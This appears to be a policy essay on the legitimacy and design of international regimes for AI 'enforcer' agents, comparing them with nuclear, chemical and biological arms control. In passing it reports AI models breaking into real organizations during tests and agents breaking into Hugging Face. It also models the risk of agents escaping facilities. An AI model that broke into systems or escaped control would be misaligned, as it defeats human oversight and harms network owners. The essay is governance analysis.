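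This works less well for judging how an enforcer uses its agents, because someone has to see the targets to tell whether a mission was defensive. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as independent assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers' money. They might reassure Congress, but China would hardly accept the word of a laboratory that works for the Pentagon. Inspectors chosen by the excluded states would be more convincing abroad, but American officials would trust them less with secrets.

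Anthropic faced a milder version of this conflict over METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing details from the report made METR's work harder to check. But he said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but an enforcer could use the same reasoning to withhold almost anything about how its agents improve.

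States without nuclear weapons have had to compromise between keeping secrets and proving compliance. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant because it wanted to protect their designs. The two sides eventually agreed that Brazil could keep the centrifuges behind screens while inspectors checked the uranium going in and coming out. An enforcer could similarly hide its agents' parameters while letting inspectors monitor the tasks people give the agents and the commands the agents send to other networks.

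## Who should be an enforcer, and what would make the choice legitimate

Inspectors can find out what an enforcer does with its agents, but not whether it had any right to do it. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce rules, and an enforcer could have power, effectiveness and acceptance without it. Suppose an enforcer traces a rogue agent to 4,000 servers in Brazil and orders the company that owns them to disconnect them. The enforcer has power if it can make the company obey, effectiveness if disconnecting the servers stops the rogue agent, and acceptance if most Brazilians believe it was entitled to give the order.

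*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) divides this right into two parts. The institution must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing those who break them, and other people must have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on agreeing with each rule. The Brazilian company would then have a reason to disconnect its servers even if it doubted that this order was wise. That matters in an emergency, when the company has no time to check the evidence.

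Legitimacy is also less demanding than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none to work with.

### What Buchanan and Keohane would ask of an enforcer

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and they add three further criteria. They reject three simpler tests. State consent is not enough because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but a weak democracy often has no practical way to refuse, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would require institutions that do not exist.

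To be minimally morally acceptable, the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. An enforcer that caused deaths by mistakenly shutting down a hospital could still meet this criterion if it stopped and changed its methods, but not if it kept accepting such deaths in order to act faster.

Comparative benefit means providing something that people could not otherwise get. An institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better. If bounded agents and well-repaired software could stop rogue agents, a standing general agent would fail this test. An enforcer that passes today could fail in five years if better defences exist by then.

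Institutional integrity requires an institution's conduct to match its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. An enforcer would have the same fault if it promised to remove every banned agent but ignored its allies' agents.

Outsiders can't judge any of this without information, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An American enforcer that reported faithfully to Congress would have a similar defect for Brazil. Outsiders must be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who judges the institution and by what standards. If an institution keeps withholding the information they need, outsiders may presume it illegitimate,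 much as a buyer distrusts a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car.

RUSI applies a similar test to access rules. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models under a published law, whereas the American order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold. An enforcer would have to keep some secrets, but it could publish its rules for choosing targets even when it could not name the targets.

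Two features of the standard make it too lenient for an enforcer. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions that generally do not use coercion, but an enforcer's agents would force their way into other people's computers. They also say an institution can be legitimate while failing one or two criteria if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be terrible, and it is able and willing to improve. An enforcer could claim this exception in every emergency, so someone else would have to decide whether it applied.

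### Consent, compensation and speed

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask which policy goals would matter more than usual if machines far surpassed people. They do not propose an enforcer, but several of their goals are relevant to choosing one.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that consent would count for as much as it does now. A "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, could get a government to sign without its meaningful agreement. They suggest that consent might count only if the weaker party had a qualified AI adviser of its own. An enforcer negotiating with excluded states would therefore have to let them use advisers that it had not built and could not switch off.

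Bostrom and colleagues also argue that anyone exposed to the risks of advanced AI should share in its benefits. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could die if it goes wrong. Compensation has to come in advance if the victims might be dead afterwards or the culprit unable to pay. To use invented figures, suppose an enforcer's agents give each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million yearly chance of being killed, and fair compensation for certain death would be $5 million. The enforcer would owe each person $5 a year, or $40 billion in total. Some people would deny that any payment makes the risk acceptable. The enforcer could argue that it owes less, because its agents would protect the same people from other dangers.

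Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. Countries that do not yet know who will lead in AI might likewise prefer guaranteed limits on any enforcer to a small chance of becoming the enforcer. A country that expects to lead has less reason to agree, so these limits are easier to negotiate early.

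An enforcer may also need to act quickly. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to decide quickly and act globally, or else to slow AI development enough for ordinary deliberation. If slowing down fails, the most open and representative candidate for enforcer may not be able to act in time.

### Having the technology first

The easiest way to choose an enforcer is to accept whoever already has the agents. Nobody has to disarm or rely on a promise to acquire skills later. Whoever has the agents may even become the enforcer without being formally chosen. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe hegemony based on an ever-growing technological lead as perhaps the most ethically troubling of their four options, but "perhaps not unlikely".

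The five permanent members of the UN Security Council got their seats as the principal victors, or recognized great powers, of the Second World War, not under this rule. None of them had tested a nuclear weapon when they signed the Charter in June 1945. The list has not changed since, even though the distribution of power has shifted, the UN has grown from 51 members to 193, and countries such as India, Brazil, Germany and Japan have sought permanent seats. Adding a country requires the approval of all five.

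The International Atomic Energy Agency selects its Board of Governors by a rule that lets the Board's membership change over time. Each year the outgoing Board designates the member states most advanced in nuclear technology, along with the most advanced state in any region that would otherwise be left out. In practice it fills 13 of the 35 seats this way, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 by region. No member has a veto.

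Choosing enforcers by who had the technology on a fixed date, or by who is most advanced in it, rewards states for acquiring it. A fixed date encourages a rush to meet the deadline unless it has already passed when the rule is adopted, as the NPT's had. A rule based on who is most advanced encourages a permanent race. That incentive is weak for the IAEA's Board, because a seat brings a vote on inspections and budgets but no permission to own a bomb. India has had a seat for decades without joining the NPT. An AI regime could similarly give a capable outsider a say in running the system without permission to use agents against others.

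### India's waiver in 2008

A late developer may still become too important to exclude. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Except for the five recognized nuclear powers, the group later refused most nuclear trade with any country that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. This shut out India, which kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors.

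By 2005 the United States wanted a closer partnership with India, partly to balance China, and American companies wanted to sell reactors there. The two governments negotiated an exception. India agreed to separate its civil and military programmes, open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted the waiver by consensus, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter terms. India kept its weapons and still did not join the NPT.

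The waiver brought more Indian reactors under inspection, and India had a better record than Pakistan of keeping its technology from spreading. But Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, which suggests that India's size and usefulness to Washington mattered at least as much as its record. Other countries could conclude that a state that builds what is forbidden, behaves well and becomes a valuable partner will eventually win acceptance. A 34-year wait like India's makes that a weak incentive, but a country with a powerful AI agent might become impossible to ignore much sooner.

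An AI regime could reduce the incentive to become a capable outsider by publishing what such an outsider would get for accepting inspections, and by offering less than an enforcer's rights. Refusing to deal with the outsider at all would leave its agents uninspected.

### A good safety record

Choosing the safest developer seems fairer than choosing the first, but a record of no accidents can result from careful work, little experience or a failure to look for accidents. As a rough statistical rule, a system that has run *n* times without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A newcomer with 1,000 clean tests can claim only that its agents break out less than once in about 333 runs. Anthropic's models broke into real organizations about once in 23,500 tests, so the newcomer would need about 70,000 clean tests to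 show that it was at least as safe.

Choosing enforcers by their safety records gives candidates another reason to build agents, because they have to run agents many times to earn a record. It also rewards candidates that hide incidents or avoid searching old logs. A better rule would give credit for finding and reporting failures, and have outsiders run the same tests on every candidate. Even then, good results would be evidence only about the agents, not about the people giving them orders.

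### Voters, regions and excluded states

Accountability at home restrains the people who direct an enforcer. Courts can stop an unlawful mission, journalists can expose it, and voters can remove the leaders who ordered it. Choosing enforcers by this accountability has a large advantage, because candidates do not have to build anything. It also encourages governments to keep independent courts, although some might settle for an oversight committee that never refuses them. Its main weakness is that foreigners, the most likely victims of an enforcer's mistakes, have no vote.

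Regional representation gives some of them a voice, but it also starts contests within regions. Pakistan opposes a permanent Security Council seat for India, and Italy opposes one for Germany. If every region needed its own enforcer, regions without strong agents would have to acquire them. A seat also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Rwanda was an elected member of the Security Council in 1994 while its government was carrying out a genocide. Buchanan and Keohane cite Libya's chairing of the UN Human Rights Commission in 2003.

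Consent from those excluded addresses the issue more directly, but it is hard to obtain freely. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states objected to the veto, and the great powers made clear that there would be no United Nations without it. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft to make the point. The smaller states accepted the veto, arguably without endorsing it.

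Requiring unanimous consent would let any dictatorship block an arrangement that protected everyone else. It would also encourage states to hold out for payment, and a state with an agent programme to give up could ask for more. Consent from a large majority of excluded states, including most of the democracies among them, would be a more workable test. To discourage states from building agents just to demand more, the regime could offer the same benefits to every state that joins, whether or not it has a programme.

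### Taking turns

Rotation would prevent any country from treating the role as its own. The Security Council's ten elected members, for example, serve for two years and cannot immediately run again. But a country that has operated an agent would still know how to do so after its term, and might keep a copy of the agent. If five enforcers served two-year terms and none returned, 25 countries would have operated the agents within ten years. Each future enforcer would also need to train staff before its term, probably on agents of its own.

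Rotating the authority to approve missions would avoid most of this. The agents would stay in one place, and a changing group of countries would hold the keys that start them. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being reachable in time. The chance of reaching enough of them is about 59 percent if all five must approve and about 99 percent if any three are enough.

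Suppose also that each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive mission. A single keyholder would approve it 10 percent of the time, but three or more of the five would do so only about 0.9 percent of the time. The calculation treats their decisions as independent, but keyholders who were close allies or relied on the same intelligence would be more likely to make the same mistake.

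### Five candidates

The six rules favour different candidates.

| Candidate | First to have agents | Safety record | Accountability at home | Regional balance | Consent of the excluded | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through its companies | Mostly its companies' | Courts, press and elections, limited by secrecy | None | Some allies, with growing doubts | None offered |
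| China | Close behind | Little public evidence | Weak | None | Possibly some developing countries | None offered |
| Group of middle powers | No | Short | Strong in many members | Good if members come from several regions | Better prospects | Members could take turns |
| Private laboratory | Yes | Longest public record, including break-ins | Owners, regulators and courts | None | Customers are not states | A government could replace it |
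| International agency | No | None | No voters of its own | Good if its board is balanced | Best prospects | Easy for its board |

The United States is the strongest candidate if the enforcer has to start immediately. It has the leading companies and strong domestic institutions, but its use of controls in June 2026 worried even close allies. Washington has shown that it can withdraw models, and the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats this as a threat to Britain's ability to protect its own networks. In *Locked Down*, the commentator Leicht thinks security agencies will inevitably take more control of frontier AI. He warns that trusting this process blindly could entrench those in charge and leave the technology to spies or "capricious political appointees".

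China would balance American power, and its free models have won it users in countries that distrust Washington. But its courts and press are not independent of the ruling party, so few people inside the country could stop an abusive mission. China would not qualify under a rule based on domestic accountability, but it might under one based on regional balance or on avoiding a dangerous rivalry. Excluding China, which could build its own agents anyway, would risk repeating India's case on a much larger scale.

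A group of middle powers, such as Canada, Brazil, Japan and South Africa, would probably frighten fewer countries. The group lacks the leading agents, so making it an enforcer would mean helping it acquire them or starting another development programme. Its members could hold keys without possessing agents, but China might doubt the independence of Japan and Canada, which are American allies.

Private laboratories know the agents best. Their governments can fine them or replace their managers, which is harder to do to a great power. But the laboratories also answer to investors, and their influence over governments is growing. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of about 350 experts, 75 percent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70 percent thought frontier AI laboratories would be the most powerful of these actors. The respondents' chief worries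 included regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to oversee them.

An international agency has the best claim to represent those it would protect, but it would have to borrow or build its AI agents, and its members might disagree when it needed to act. If it were poorly designed, its largest funder could also control it.

No candidate has both the strongest capability and the best prospects for consent, which is a reason to divide the job. A laboratory could maintain the agents under American law, a mixed group of countries could approve missions, and an international body could hear complaints. This would still depend on the laboratory and the US government complying when the countries refused a mission, because the two would physically control the agents.

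### What Americans tell pollsters

Public opinion is evidence about acceptance rather than legitimacy, and most of the relevant surveys are American. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Multinational and public-private partnerships ranked above the US government and private firms.

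The respondents favoured partnerships even though most of them cared about national rivalry. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have chosen it because they rejected every option.

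A similar pattern appears in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among those who knew least about current AI. For AI that far exceeds human abilities, 65 percent considered the concentration of power in its creators a good reason not to develop it.

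The two surveys suggest that Americans might accept a multinational enforcer, although neither asked about agents that would break into foreign networks. Americans may be less keen to pay for a fair distribution of AI's benefits, because Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that they broadly agree with sharing them but rank it low among their priorities. None of these surveys shows what Brazilians or Kenyans, who would live under someone else's enforcer, would accept.

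### Time limits, removal, liability and appeal

An unequal role is easier to accept if outsiders can end it. A time limit makes this easier than a right of removal does. With 150 member states and a two-thirds rule, removing an enforcer would take 100 votes, so 51 supporters could block the removal. If the enforcer's mandate lapsed unless two-thirds voted to renew it, 51 opponents could end it.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto its own expulsion from the UN, whereas the IAEA's Board designates its most advanced members for only a year at a time. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated place to Egypt instead of South Africa, which was more advanced in nuclear technology but was under apartheid and suspected of seeking the bomb. Losing the place did not stop South Africa's weapons programme, so an AI regime would need to take away an enforcer's access to agents as well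 as its vote. It would also need a successor ready, or the world could lose its defence when the enforcer's mandate expired.

Liability would give the enforcer a reason to be careful during its term. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody proves it was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. An AI enforcer could accept the same rule and put money into a fund beforehand, so that victims would not have to sue a great power. Overly strict liability might make it hesitate in an emergency, so the fund could cover honest mistakes while courts punished reckless ones.

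A right of appeal can work even against the Security Council. After 2001, the Council's sanctions committee froze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda, with no independent review. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged the European rules that enforced the freeze, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled them as applied to him. The next year the Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or the Council intervenes.

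An AI enforcer may have to disconnect servers before their owner can appeal. Rules could still require the enforcer to restore them within a day unless a tribunal agreed to keep them offline. An appeal cannot undo a death or recall stolen data, so missions that risked either would need approval beforehand.

### Whether holders would give it up

A state with the world's strongest agents can ignore an expired mandate, a tribunal or a bill. It might also sincerely believe that nobody else is ready to take over. The permanent members of the Security Council have kept their privileges for more than eighty years and would probably resist losing them.

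Governments sometimes give up a privileged role. Until 2016, the US Commerce Department supervised the central directory of internet names and addresses through a contract with ICANN, a nonprofit. Other governments had long complained about this. In 2014 the department announced that it would hand over supervision to a body of companies, engineers, governments and users, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Four American states sued to stop the handover and failed. But the power the department gave up was mostly clerical and rarely used, and the United States kept far more important means of influence over the internet.

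An enforcer would be giving up much more. Outsiders would have a better chance of enforcing the limits if these were technical as well as legal, for example if the chips running the agents stopped working without regular approval from several countries. Those countries would have to secure this arrangement before the agents were deployed. An enforcer with strong enough agents might eventually find a way around it, so even a well-designed time limit depends on outsiders' ability to enforce it.

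## Equal bans and a single international holder

An equal ban would forbid the restricted agents to every party, including the United States and China. Under the other main alternative, a single international body would hold the agents and no country would have its own. Because no country would have the agents under either design, nobody would have to persuade an enforcer to give them up. Both designs would also avoid dividing states into two classes, at least on paper, but a ban would leave the world with fewer defences, and a single holder would be a very powerful institution.

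### Protective work under the biological and chemical treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapons on the same terms for every member. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to both, while no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Both conventions also let members handle the banned substances to protect themselves against such weapons.

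The biological convention's exception depends on purpose. Article I forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the text doesn't specify how much anthrax a vaccine test needs. The same article bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no protective exception. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would spread its contents. American officials considered this defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the convention. The convention has no inspectors to investigate such disputes.

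The chemical convention adds numerical limits. A member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and VX, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Members must declare both facilities and admit inspectors.

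If all 193 members held their full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3 percent of the 72,000 tonnes that states declared under the convention. A tonne could still kill many people, so the limit does more to prevent chemical warfare than to prevent a murder or a terrorist attack.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the biological convention in 1972 and soon began building the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Biopreparat ran much of it under cover of its official work, making vaccines and other medical products, which the convention permits.

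In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not send inspectors. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

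Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The treaty had no inspections, so American compliance did not reassure the people who were breaking it.

The great powers could tolerate the weakness of the biological convention because they had nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who thought germ weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The researchers find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. AI agents may have no substitute either. The convention therefore does little to show that great powers would accept an equal ban on agents, though it is strong evidence that such a ban would need inspectors.

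### A defensive exception open to every party

Together, the two conventions suggest an option between a total ban and a class of enforcers, in which every party could keep a small, declared defensive programme under the same limits. For AI agents, the limit would have to be on computing capacity, because anyone with one copy of an agent can make many more. For example, each party might run restricted agents at one inspected facility, on no more than 64 chips and with no connection to outside networks.

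Such an exception would cover studying captured rogue agents and running simulated contests between attackers and defenders. It would not let anyone send a restricted agent into a foreign network, which would be an enforcer's main task. Whether the exception is broad enough therefore depends on whether defence requires standing general agents.

A somewhat broader exception could resemble the chemical convention's rule on tear gas, which members may not use in war but may use for policing at home. Governments could likewise run approved agents on networks in their own territory. But governments can interpret such exceptions broadly. Russia described its 2002 operation against militants holding hostages in a Moscow theatre as law enforcement, though its forces pumped in an anaesthetic gas and more than 120 hostages died.

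Equality also creates more places where something can go wrong. Suppose each defensive facility has an independent one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of letting an agent escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 0.5 percent a year with five facilities and about 18 percent with 193. The real number of facilities would probably be much lower than 193, since only about two dozen states have declared facilities for the most dangerous chemicals and neighbouring countries could share a laboratory.

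### What the draft superintelligence agreement bans

The most detailed proposal for an equal ban on AI is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Article I forbids every party from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the agreement's practical limits apply to training.

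The draft would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ calculations and further training of models that predate the agreement at 10²³. The lower limit is meant to stop people from greatly improving models that nobody can recall because their parameters are already public.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually make these limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ calculations would achieve after four years what took 81 times as many at the start. In about two and a half years, one chip could do the work of the 16 that the draft lets people own without monitoring. Inspectors would interview researchers as well as count chips, and approved training runs could use only methods on an official list.

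Existing agents could keep running under the draft. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run, because once one exists, governments would need more invasive controls on use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that even models short of superintelligence can already need such controls.

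Freezing development would also preserve existing leads. Parties could access models that others had trained only if the owners agreed. American companies could keep their strongest agents, while a country without any could not train its own.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a stricter and more equal rule. Every party would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, for both civilian and military purposes. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft, about 30 models in 2025 had been trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Miotti's treaty would require their owners to shut all of them down. A government that depended on such models would find that much harder to accept than a freeze.

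### Who governs the ban, and who is outside it

The MIRI draft applies its main prohibition equally to all parties but gives the United States and China more control over the agreement. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which sets policy and can veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The two governments could also jointly amend the agreement for everyone.

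Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can act quickly. The arrangement would come much closer to a condominium than anything the two countries agreed in 2026, although neither could lawfully build a superintelligence. Because a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's consensus, either country could block one on its own territory, and the other would have to rely partly on its spies.

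*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same rules but gives more countries a say in governing. Each party would have one vote in an annual conference. A 15-member council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority could order a challenge inspection, so no country could veto an inspection of itself. This is fairer to small states, which may make Washington and Beijing less likely to accept it.

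Both drafts treat outsiders more harshly than members. Only members could own chips and factories that might contribute to a superintelligence. The MIRI agreement's ban would also apply to countries that refused to join. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still use force against it after it left if it tried to build a superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets a member leave on three months' notice and doesn't require it to dismantle its reactors.

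### Enforcing a ban without advanced agents

An obvious objection to an equal ban is that someone will eventually break it, and the countries that obeyed will have nothing comparable to stop the violator with. The usual comparison is to police guns, since disarming a city's police would not disarm its criminals.

But stopping someone from building an agent may take different tools from fighting one that already exists. Governments can withhold chips, freeze assets and impose sanctions. If those measures fail, Article XII of the MIRI draft authorizes "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. None of this requires an advanced AI agent. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, long before such agents existed.

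The ban would still have armed enforcers, though with conventional weapons. Article XII lets any party act on credible evidence, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The acting country must publicly explain its target and stop once the danger is over. The council then reviews the action. But few countries could destroy a foreign data centre, and none could bomb one in the United States or China without risking nuclear war. Because the council decides by consensus, either power could also block a finding that its attack was unjustified.

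Enforcement also has to be fast. Suppose a government expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. It could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. A superintelligence might need far more computation than that, but the other parties would have little time to agree on sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade to respond, but it would also end the safe uses of AI that the draft is meant to preserve.

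Conventional enforcement is weakest once a violator has a finished agent and has copied it to many places, and an enforcer's own agents might help at that point. Suppose, with invented figures, that under either regime there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone completes an illegal agent. That agent causes a catastrophe 80 percent of the time if nobody has a comparable one, and 30 percent of the time if enforcers do. Giving enforcers agents then lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1.6 to 0.6 percent. This is worthwhile only if the enforcers' own agents, leaders and security failures add less than one percentage point to that risk.

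Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology would help that much. They expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to favour attackers so heavily that adequate defence is infeasible. They also expect a dangerous period when AI systems can attack critical computers and defenders have not yet secured all of them. If they are right, the 30 percent in the example should be closer to 80, and enforcers would be harder to justify.

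### The Baruch Plan

The idea of a single international holder dates from the start of the nuclear age. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the committee unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspecting national plants, because it thought governments would argue endlessly about which uses of the material were peaceful. If the authority alone could mine uranium, a secret national mine would be a violation whatever its purpose.

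Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. His proposal also kept the veto.

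On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each side had proposed a sequence of steps that left the other exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. A more generous American offer might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" develop one, despite Robert Oppenheimer's warnings. If he believed that, he had little reason to make concessions.

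AI would make the order of steps even harder to agree on. China would want American companies to surrender their best models before it opened its data centres, and the United States would want the reverse. A company could also secretly keep a copy of a model it had handed over, in which case the international body would not be the only holder.

### One laboratory or several

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, revive the idea of a monopoly for AI. Their consortium would be the only institution permitted to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs everywhere else and would restrict chip exports to countries that had not signed. *Taking control* (2023) also combines the consortium with a global limit on computing, so that the consortium's researchers could work without being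 drawn into a race.

The consortium would start by trying to build provably safe systems about as capable as those of 2023. It would expand their abilities slowly and stop if it could not prove the systems safe. Its first products would probably be scientific discoveries, such as medical advances, which it could share with every member at almost no expense. A poor country might therefore gain more from joining than from trying to build its own model.

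Security would limit how fully members could share in the project. The facility would be cut off from the internet, each scientist would know only part of the work, and leaking secrets could lead to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad membership in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Even safety techniques might have to stay secret from member states, because someone could use them to get more out of today's largest models. Most members would have to trust a small group of insiders, much as excluded states would have to trust an enforcer. The proposal doesn't address whether governments would agree to any of this.

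The consortium is also designed to develop AI, not to defend anyone with it. Its laboratory has no internet connection, so it cannot expel a rogue agent from a hospital's network. The members could make the consortium an enforcer too, but no country would then have comparable agents to resist it, even if its director or largest funder took control.

In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio, who later helped design Scientist AI, called for a network of publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories in several countries. Under multilateral oversight, they would study how to make AI safe and prepare defences in case someone else built a rogue system. With several laboratories, the work would not depend on a single one that could fail or fall into the wrong hands.

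The network would be less likely to be out of action in an emergency, but more likely to lose an agent to thieves. Suppose each laboratory has a 2 percent yearly chance of losing its agent to thieves and a 10 percent chance of being out of action in an emergency. With one laboratory, those are the risks to the whole system. With five independent laboratories that all hold the agent, the chance that all five are out of action falls to 0.001 percent, but the yearly chance of at least one theft rises to about 9.6 percent. The laboratories could reduce the risk of theft if they all shared defensive findings but only some kept the most dangerous agents. Any of them could then warn the others of an attack, but fewer could respond with an equally dangerous agent.

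### Incentives to cheat

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare ways of governing a powerful technology partly by what a state would gain from cheating and how easily others would notice. A two-tier regime does fairly well on both. A tenth country with nuclear weapons would change the balance of power much less than the first did, so an excluded state that cheats gains less. The holders can also detect many violations by tracking goods that cross borders, without closely monitoring what happens inside each country. But the holders may keep racing one another.

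An equal limit also restrains the leading countries, which makes cheating more tempting for them. If several countries stop just below the same threshold, one that secretly crosses it could overtake the others. Inspectors would have to learn how each country uses its computers, and great powers are likely to resist such inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a limit might even increase the danger by keeping many competitors close to a breakthrough.

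Under an international monopoly, inspectors would mostly need to check that no country had enough computing power to build a rival system, and would have less need to find out what each country was doing with its permitted chips. If the monopoly were far enough ahead, a cheater would have little hope of catching up. The main fear would be that one country might capture the institution. To prevent this, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring several major powers to consent before a training run could start, and putting the facility where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons.

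A consortium would struggle to keep a large lead while being as cautious as Hausenloy and colleagues want. If it stops whenever it can't prove safety, it will lose ground to a secret project that continues. If its lead were about the 6 to 12 months that Amodei estimates American companies have over Chinese ones, a one-year pause would use it up. Preventing secret projects would then depend on chip controls and inspections almost as strict as those of an equal ban. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves think it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is the most feasible.

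| | Two-tier regime | Equal ban with a protective exception | Single international holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Low: some states may hold agents and others may not | High in the main rule; governance and enforcement may favour great powers | High between states; low between the institution's insiders and everyone else |
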